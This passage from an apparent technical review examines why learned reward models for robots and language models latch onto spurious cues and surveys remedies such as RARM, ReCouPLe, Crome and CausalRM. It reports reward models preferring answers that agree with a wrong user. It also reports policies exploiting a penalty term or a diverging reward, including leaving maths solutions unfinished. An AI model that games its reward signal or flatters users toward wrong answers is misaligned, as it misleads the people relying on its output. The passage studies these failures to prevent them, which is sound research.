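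Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most of those failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, the figure was 54%, close to chance. These wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training could therefore raise the reward by turning ordinary failures into either successes or wrong-drawer failures.

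When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

Robometer's training data may explain this. Its wrong-instruction examples pair videos of different tasks, and a model can often reject those by recognising the general activity. Only videos in which a robot opens different drawers of the same cabinet would require it to check which drawer the instruction names.

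### Cues in language reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes language reward models that rely on several correlated cues at once, each of which carries some information about quality. The known cues include length, confident wording, agreement with the user, the position of an answer, extra white space and invented supporting details. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

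Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models. Four were recent and among the best available, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems, each with a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a longer version of the correct answer. A reward model that judged only correctness would choose the short and long correct answers over the wrong one equally often.

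The older model favoured the long correct answers, but it could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones when the lengths were similar. Several newer models were trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, but they favoured short answers instead, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

The reward models also favored confident wording. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

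To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each model got right without a suggested answer, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |
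| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The first column should be zero, because every model could identify the right answer when the user made no suggestion. So the problem isn't that the models can't work out the answer, though that may have been the problem in Itch Scratching.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations were about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. This is weaker evidence of a mistake than the length test, because the answers also differed in quality, and some models' typical answers may be better.

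*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied vision-language models that judge answers about images and favour the more informative one. The original test data hid this reliance on informativeness, because the more informative answer was the wrong choice in only 32% of pairs. The judges were more than 65% accurate on that data, but their accuracy fell to just above chance when the researchers raised the 32% share to 50%.

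Those two figures imply that accuracy differs greatly between the two kinds of pair. For example, a judge whose accuracy fell from 65% to 52% would have to be right about 88% of the time when the more informative answer was better and about 16% of the time when it was worse.

### Does size help?

Few of these studies vary model size alone. The clearest comparison among language models is between the two Skywork-Qwen models, which share a training procedure and a model family. The larger one has about 13 times as many weights and agreed with wrong users roughly half as often. Its rewards also correlated slightly less with writing style (0.09 on average, compared with 0.12 for the smaller model).

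This compares only one pair of models, and their questions differed because each was tested on those it could answer. Size isn't the only influence, because AllenAI-Llama also has 8 billion weights and agreed with wrong users more often than the smallest Skywork model did.

In robot reward models, size made less difference. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested four series of models in two sizes each. The table gives their F1 scores for detecting when progress falls. F1 combines the share of real falls that a model detects with the share of its predicted falls that are real.

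| Series | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 0.171 (2 billion weights) | 0.169 (8 billion) |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.202 (3 billion) | 0.211 (8 billion) |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | 0.242 (4 billion) | 0.226 (8 billion) |
| RynnValue | 0.235 (4 billion) | 0.236 (8 billion) |

One step in ten was a fall, so a model that predicted a fall at every step would score about 0.18. None of these models, large or small, scored much higher.

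The strongest general-purpose models did better. Given the whole video, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.37 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.35, while Anthropic's cheaper models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 0.18 and 0.12. More capable models may therefore detect setbacks more often, but these models differ in more than size, and even the best missed about three quarters of the falls.

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found that size had mixed effects on the average error in predicted progress. Going from 4 to 8 billion weights reduced RoboReward's error from 0.275 to 0.230, but raised the error of Molmo2, a general-purpose model, from 0.282 to 0.335. Their own model had only 4 billion weights and an error of 0.081. They trained it on simulated collisions, missed grasps and drops, with progress targets that fell after each failure. The test used the same kind of targets,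 which gave their model an advantage, but the gap is much larger than any effect of size in the comparison.

### Why correlated features are hard to separate

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give a causal account of these failures in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They treat each comparison as an experiment in which the labeller receives a prompt and two answers, and the outcome is the labeller's choice. A reward model has to predict what labellers would choose in comparisons they were never shown.

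Since no dataset can contain every possible text, the model has to work with underlying features, such as truthfulness or length. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are the features of the two answers, one of the conditions for reliable prediction is

$$0<P(Z=z,\;Z'=z')<1$$

for every combination of values $z$ and $z'$, including features of the prompt. In other words, every combination has to be possible in the data. If complete answers are almost always long, then few comparisons can show whether labellers want completeness or length.

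Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as the features become more correlated. They used answers rated for truthfulness, $z_1$, and for following instructions, $z_2$, and generated labels from the reward $r=\tfrac14z_1+\tfrac34z_2$. The reward models received the text but not the ratings. In the test pairs, the ratings either had the same correlation as in the training data or were negatively correlated.

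| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy under a negative correlation fell by almost 7 points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to normal conditions. The gap in the first row can't come from a correlation in training. Pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better are probably harder to judge.

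Both features affect the true reward here, so neither is a distractor. The model misjudges how much weight to give each. Unlimited data could in principle correct this, because even at a correlation of 0.9 some answers are high on one feature and low on the other.

In their other experiment, some labellers judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward model received each labeller's criterion as an input. In the original data, the helpfulness group saw only requests for help, and the harmlessness group saw only attempts to provoke harmful answers. All three reward models they tried did well on new examples with the same pairing. When the researchers swapped the prompts between the groups, accuracy fell below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the swapped prompts improved as more of the training data broke the link between the labeller's criterion and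 the type of prompt.

These reward models used features from a pretrained language model. Good features didn't make up for comparisons that never separated the labeller's aim from the prompt.

### What carries over from small networks

Preference comparisons can't distinguish between reward functions that fit them equally well, however large the network is. A large model can choose better between them only by using other information, such as what it learned in pretraining.

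That information seems to help most when a mistake is visible without reading the instruction. In Liang, Lin and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models were much more likely to predict a fall in progress after a robot dropped something than at other times, but barely more likely to do so after it put an object in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback in almost any video, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress until one checks where the object should have gone.

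Pretraining may also reduce the data needed to correct mistakes. Robometer improved with only five to ten runs per task from a single source, while Tien and colleagues' small network still learned a misidentified reward after they added 500 runs from its own policies. A likely reason is that Robometer could already represent whether a cup was empty or stacked and only had to give those features more weight. This is an inference from two very different experiments. Robometer's policies also had a person reporting success, and its added data included credit for partial completion as well as comparisons.

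Larger datasets cover more behaviour, which should prevent some failures, like the spoon that went past the mouth. But if nearly all of a million videos show competent robots, elapsed time will still correlate with progress, and collecting more videos like them won't change that.

A larger model also has more features to confuse with the right one. The arm in Reacher had eight irrelevant inputs, while a model that sees video can use the background, the camera angle or cups stacked before the run began. Missing inputs also remain a problem. Hiding the important part of the scene made nearly every model in Liang, Lin and colleagues' tests less accurate. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most of the models that compared pairs of frames still predicted progress.

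There is therefore good evidence that large reward models can be misidentified, for much the same reasons as small ones, but much weaker evidence on whether this happens less often in large models. None of these studies trained small and large reward models on the same comparisons and then trained policies on each, as Tien and colleagues did with their small networks. The Skywork results suggest that size can reduce reliance on a cue, while the robot results suggest that size often makes little difference when the training data stay the same.

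## What reduces misidentification?

Several methods reduce misidentification, mostly by adding information that the comparisons lack. A real robot folded clothes in 25 of 30 attempts after training with a reward that required a close match to one successful run, compared with 7 after training only on success and failure. In simulation, using the reason for each preference raised a reward model's accuracy from 60% to 82% on pairs where a misleading correlation did not hold. Penalizing the policy for straying from the preference data requires no such information, but it made the policy worse when Tien and colleagues tried it. Removing distractors, averaging several reward models, ranking runs actively and adding failed robot runs have also helped in some experiments.

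### Penalising a policy for leaving the data

A reward model's errors do most harm in states that its data rarely include, so one remedy is to keep the policy out of those states. Tien and colleagues tried this with the kind of classifier they used to estimate KL divergence. They trained it beforehand and subtracted the estimated divergence from the learned reward, which amounts to training a policy on

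$$\hat r_{\text{pen}}(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,\ell(s,a),$$

where $\ell$ is the classifier's log-odds that a step came from a policy, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. They tried strengths of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The penalty didn't help, and both performance and misidentification got worse. Tien and colleagues concluded that the policy had exploited the penalty as well as the reward.

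This could happen because they never updated the classifier. In the earlier example of an arm with a small bonus for speed, suppose the joint's velocity $v$ (positive when clockwise) stays between −2 and 2 in the preference data, and the policy in the classifier's training data spins clockwise at 100. The function $\ell=0.2\,(v-50)$ then separates the two sources almost perfectly. The table leaves out the distance to the target, which subtracts at most 2 per step and doesn't change the order.

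| Behaviour | Speed bonus | $\ell$ | Total, $\lambda=0.1$ | Total, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest on the target | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 |
| Spin clockwise at 100 | 5 | 10 | 4 | −5 |
| Spin anticlockwise at 100 | 5 | −30 | 8 | 35 |

The stronger penalty stops the clockwise spin but makes the anticlockwise spin more attractive, because the classifier's output for that spin is far below zero and subtracting it adds to the reward. Raising $\lambda$ further would only increase this bonus. The real classifier had three hidden layers and could compute a more sensible function, but its training didn't determine its output in states that neither source contained.

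Retraining the classifier alongside the policy would close this loophole, because the classifier would soon be trained on examples of the anticlockwise spin. But even a reliable penalty would discourage good behaviour, since an expert policy also differs from most of the preference runs. Tien and colleagues still expect that another form of penalty could work.

### Paying only for confident progress

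Another approach lets the policy visit any state but withholds reward in unfamiliar ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a reward for robots in *RARM*, using one successful demonstration of each task. They cut the demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and gave each clip a progress value from 0 to 1, based on when it occurs. A network trained on everyday videos finds the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's latest clip.

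The match counts only if its score reaches a threshold

$$\delta_j=m_j-0.5,$$

where $m_j$ is the highest score that clip $j$ gets against the demonstration's own clips. Suppose that clip $j$ has a progress value of 0.6 and that $m_j$ is 3. A match of 2.8 raises the robot's progress to 0.6 and earns a reward of 1, provided that its progress was lower before. A match of 2.2 earns nothing and leaves progress unchanged.

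An uncertain match gets zero reward, so it can't become a bonus as the classifier's penalty did. Each level of progress gives a reward at most once per run, so a policy can't build up reward by repeating a movement. But the threshold still relies on a fixed network, and a policy might find a wrong position that closely resembles the demonstration. The reward also doesn't fall when the robot loses progress, for example by dropping a cup.

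Yang and colleagues tested the reward on a two-armed robot. They adapted the policy $\pi_0$ with the same training method that Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used. The table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts after 90 training runs.

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
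| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM did best on all four tasks. Robometer's reward did worse than the plain success signal on two of them, most clearly on the handover.

These results don't isolate the effect of the confidence threshold, because RARM also had a demonstration of each task. Comparing a failed clothes-folding run with a successful one gives some indication of that effect. With the threshold, the failed run earned half as much reward as the successful one, compared with 1.89 times as much without it. This is only one pair of runs, but removing the threshold also lowered success in both simulated tasks where the researchers tried it.

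Pushing the simulated arm off course during runs also lowered success rates. A 5 cm push lowered the success rate of RARM's policies by about 5% in relative terms, and that of Robometer's by about 17%. A 20 cm push roughly halved both rates, from 95.6% to 48.2% for RARM and from 48.8% to 23.7% for Robometer. RARM's policies were much better overall, but they weren't proportionally better at recovering from a large disturbance.

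### Asking for the reason

Keeping a policy near familiar behaviour limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. Hwang and colleagues tried to correct it by attaching a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, limits how much the part of the reward unrelated to that reason can help explain the preference.

A trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$. A pretrained language model, whose weights stay fixed, turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the dot product $\phi\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

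$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The reward then splits into $r_\parallel=\phi_\parallel\cdot\theta$ and $r_\perp=\phi_\perp\cdot\theta$. As an invented two-dimensional example, let $\psi=(1,1)$ and $\theta=(2,1)$, and suppose the labeller prefers trajectory A to trajectory B.

| Trajectory | $\phi$ | $\phi_\parallel$ | $\phi_\perp$ | $r_\parallel$ | $r_\perp$ | Total reward |
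|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| B | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (−1, 1) | 9 | −1 | 8 |

For A, $\phi\cdot\psi$ is 6 and $\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ is 2, so the part of $\phi$ along the reason is $3\times(1,1)$. Ordinary training would correct little here, because the total rewards differ by 2, which gives the right choice a probability of 0.88. But that difference comes entirely from the remainder, which could represent the cube's colour.

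ReCouPLe's loss for this comparison is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_\parallel(A)-r_\parallel(B)\big)+\lambda_{\text{eq}}\big(r_\perp(A)-r_\perp(B)\big)^2+\lambda_{\text{ratio}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{ratio}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a gap between rewards into a probability. The first term trains the part along the reason to predict the preference. In the example it equals 0.69, the value for a pure guess. The second term penalises any difference in the remainder, and equals 4 before weighting. Changing A's vector to (4, 4) and B's to (3, 3) would reduce the second term to zero and give A an advantage of 3 through the reason alone. The last term limits how large a share of the reward the part along the reason can take.

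A looser version of the method allows unequal remainders and only trains the difference along the reason to be larger than the difference in the remainder.

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on the tasks with two cubes, where the robot always had to handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and blue when the robot had to place or push it. The reason was always that the cube was larger. The table shows accuracy after the researchers swapped the colours.

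| Training method | Pick, 2 tasks | Place, 2 tasks | Pick, 4 tasks | Push, 4 tasks | Place, 4 tasks | Pull, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% | 98.7% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| All tasks together, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% | 70.7% | 100.0% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| Reasons in an extra loss term | 62.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equal remainders | 82.0% | 94.0% | 77.3% | 100.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% |

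Only adding the reasons to the loss hardly helped. ReCouPLe did much better on the picking task, but slightly worse than all three alternatives on the pulling task. The constraint on the remainder seems to account for most of the gain. Without it, ReCouPLe's average accuracy on the two swapped tasks fell from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% achieved by the model trained on both tasks without reasons.

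The gains were larger when the reward model received images. With two tasks, accuracy on the picking task was 16.7% without reasons and 70.7% with them. With four tasks, ReCouPLe reached 98.0% on the pulling task, compared with 5.3% for the model trained on that task alone.

Adding comparisons also helped ReCouPLe more than it helped the ordinary method. Going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised ReCouPLe's accuracy on the picking task from 73.3% to 91.3%. Most comparisons didn't need a reason, since accuracy on that task was 78.3% with 75% of the reasons missing, only slightly below the result with all of them. Replacing the reasons' single wording with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy to 86.7%, so the method didn't depend on one exact sentence.

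The reason alone can't explain these results. It is the same sentence in every comparison, so the network still has to learn what "larger" corresponds to in the robot's data. If the larger cube were always red, the network could place redness along the reason's direction and fit every label. Training on tasks with opposite colours makes this harder, since redness predicts the right choice in one task and the wrong choice in the other. Every experiment with reasons used at least two training tasks, so the benefit depends partly on this variety. Variety also helped without reasons, as going from two tasks to four raised the ordinary model's accuracy on the picking task by almost 11 points and cut ReCouPLe's lead from 22 points to less than 7.

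The looser version of ReCouPLe did better when the reasons and the quality of the runs varied more. In a simulated pushing task, preferred runs had a blue background and rejected ones a grey background. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, ordinary training scored 23.3%, ReCouPLe with equal remainders 71.3% and the looser version 79.3%. Requiring equal remainders probably works poorly when two runs also differ in important ways that the stated reason leaves out.

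Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also did better on the cube tasks with swapped colours. The advantage was clearest in picking and pulling, although ReCouPLe's reward model was not the most accurate on pulling.

All of these tests were simulated, and a program generated every reason. In the pushing task, the program calculated how much each part of the true reward contributed to the preference and usually gave one of the largest contributors as the reason. Real labellers may give a vague reason, leave out the main one or be mistaken about why they made a choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain, and they haven't tested how many wrong reasons the method can tolerate.

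### Changing one attribute at a time

Language models can rewrite answers to create comparisons that the original data lack. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to train reward models that depend less on irrelevant features. Their method, Crome, has five steps.

1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
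2. The language model rewrites an answer to change one of these attributes. It either makes a good answer worse or a poor answer better, while trying to change as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred one.
3. The researchers place pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, since neither answer addresses that question.
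4. They keep the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train a new reward model on the original and artificial pairs together. The ties use the same loss as in Moya and colleagues' experiments.

The ties are needed because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. For example, a correct answer might have 200 words while the version with an error has 150.

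| Question | Difference in correctness | Difference in length | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 50 words | Correct answer is better |
| Unrelated | 0 | 50 words | Tie |

A reward model could fit the first row by favouring either correctness or length. A preference for length would worsen its prediction in the second row, so the two rows together favour correctness. The tie penalises any preference that remains when the question changes, so the researchers don't have to know that length was the problem.

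This test may miss some distractors. If a reward model favours answers that agree with an opinion in the user's question, replacing the question also removes the agreement. Training on the tie then does not discourage that preference.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. The table shows accuracy for Bradley–Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with 9 billion weights. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

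| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from the safety questions, and it did worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. Part of the gain may also come from knowledge in Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the new answers. In a related setup, where the reward model compares two answers directly, Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points with Gemini but by only 2.6 with a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT.

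The researchers also used reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench questions and answers without changing their meaning, to test the models that compare answers directly. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, but it only slightly reduced the effect of the alterations. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write several answers to each question and let each reward model choose the best. When the reward models chose from 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about twice as often as it lost in both settings, so its relative advantage stayed about the same with more answers. The study didn't train policies on these rewards. Reinforcement learning would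 be a stricter test because it can find more unusual answers than this kind of search.

### Splitting the model's representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, a method that changes the reward model instead of its training data. CausalRM divides the model's internal representation of an answer into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. Only the causal part determines the reward, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second output is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the non-causal part is adjusted to make that prediction fail.

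To test CausalRM with a distractor, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, both kinds of answer had the phrase equally often. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested on clean data, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. CausalRM reached 70.6% accuracy, while two methods that require the developer to name the distractor in advance reached about 67%.

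In the experiment, training without the second output lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 67.3%, so that output helped. But it isn't obvious why the method works. A distractor causes trouble because it predicts the labels, and training removes whatever predicts the labels from the non-causal part. This could push the distractor into the causal part, where it would affect the reward.

Unlike Crome's tests, this study trained policies on the learned rewards. The table shows results for maths problems from the same sources as the training data. Before reinforcement learning, the language model solved 66.9% of these problems.

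| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Problems the trained policy solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM limits the information in the representation but doesn't split it into causal and non-causal parts. Its accuracy was close to the ordinary model's, but the policy trained with it solved far fewer problems. The predicted reward and the policy's real performance diverged sharply during training, and the policy often left its solutions unfinished or without a final answer in the required format. CausalRM avoided this failure, but its policy did only slightly better than the one trained with GoalRM, which doesn't make the split either. The split may therefore account for only a small part of the gain over ordinary training.

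### What must someone know in advance?

Preference labels alone can't show which of two correlated features is the cause, so every remedy needs an assumption or extra information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can recover the causal features in two situations, provided the data vary enough.

When the developer can measure the distractor, for example by counting words, one method keeps only features that are independent of that measurement. This can discard useful information. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness isn't independent of length, so the method would discard it.

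Ng and colleagues tested this version on two planted distractors. One was the phrase "Yes, you are right", which mostly accompanied correct answers in training. Across test sets that varied this correlation, the lowest accuracy was 63% for their method and 47% for an ordinary reward model. In the other test, training reviews that mentioned colour were positive and those that mentioned size were negative. The lowest accuracy was 60% for their method and 31% for the ordinary model. The method clearly helped, although 60% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

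In the second situation, nobody can measure the distractor, but several labellers judge the answers. The proof then assumes that every labeller responds to all the causal features and that no distractor influences every labeller. If everyone prefers confident wording, for instance, the labels can't show whether it is a distractor or a real part of what people want, so that has to be decided on other grounds.

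The table compares what each remedy requires and an error that it may leave in place.

| Remedy | What it requires | Error that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the data | A reliable measure of distance from the data | A wrong reward for familiar behaviour |
| RARM | One successful run, in which later means closer to completion | Reward for a wrong state that looks like the successful run |
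| ReCouPLe | The true reason for some of the preferences, and tasks in which the distractor varies | Misuse of the stated feature in new states |
| Crome | A correct list of what makes an answer good, and a language model that can change each item | Reliance on distractors that disappear when the question changes |
| CausalRM | No named cause or distractor, but causes and distractors must be separable | Reliance on a distractor that always accompanies the cause |
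| Ng and colleagues, one measured distractor | A measurement of the distractor | Reliance on distractors that nobody measured |
| Ng and colleagues, several labellers | Knowledge of who gave each label, and labellers who share no distractor | Reliance on a distractor that influences every labeller |

Removing distractors from the inputs takes similar knowledge.

Knowing the cause of a preference doesn't always prevent misidentification. In the feeding example, a labeller could correctly explain that the spoon was closer to the mouth, but a reward model that scores the signed offset would fit that reason in every run where the spoon stays in front of the face. ReCouPLe could place the signed offset along the reason's direction with no difference in the remainder, so its loss wouldn't reveal the mistake. Correcting it requires runs in which the spoon goes too far, or other information about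 how the reward should change there. Without either, the developer has to keep the policy from moving the spoon past the mouth.
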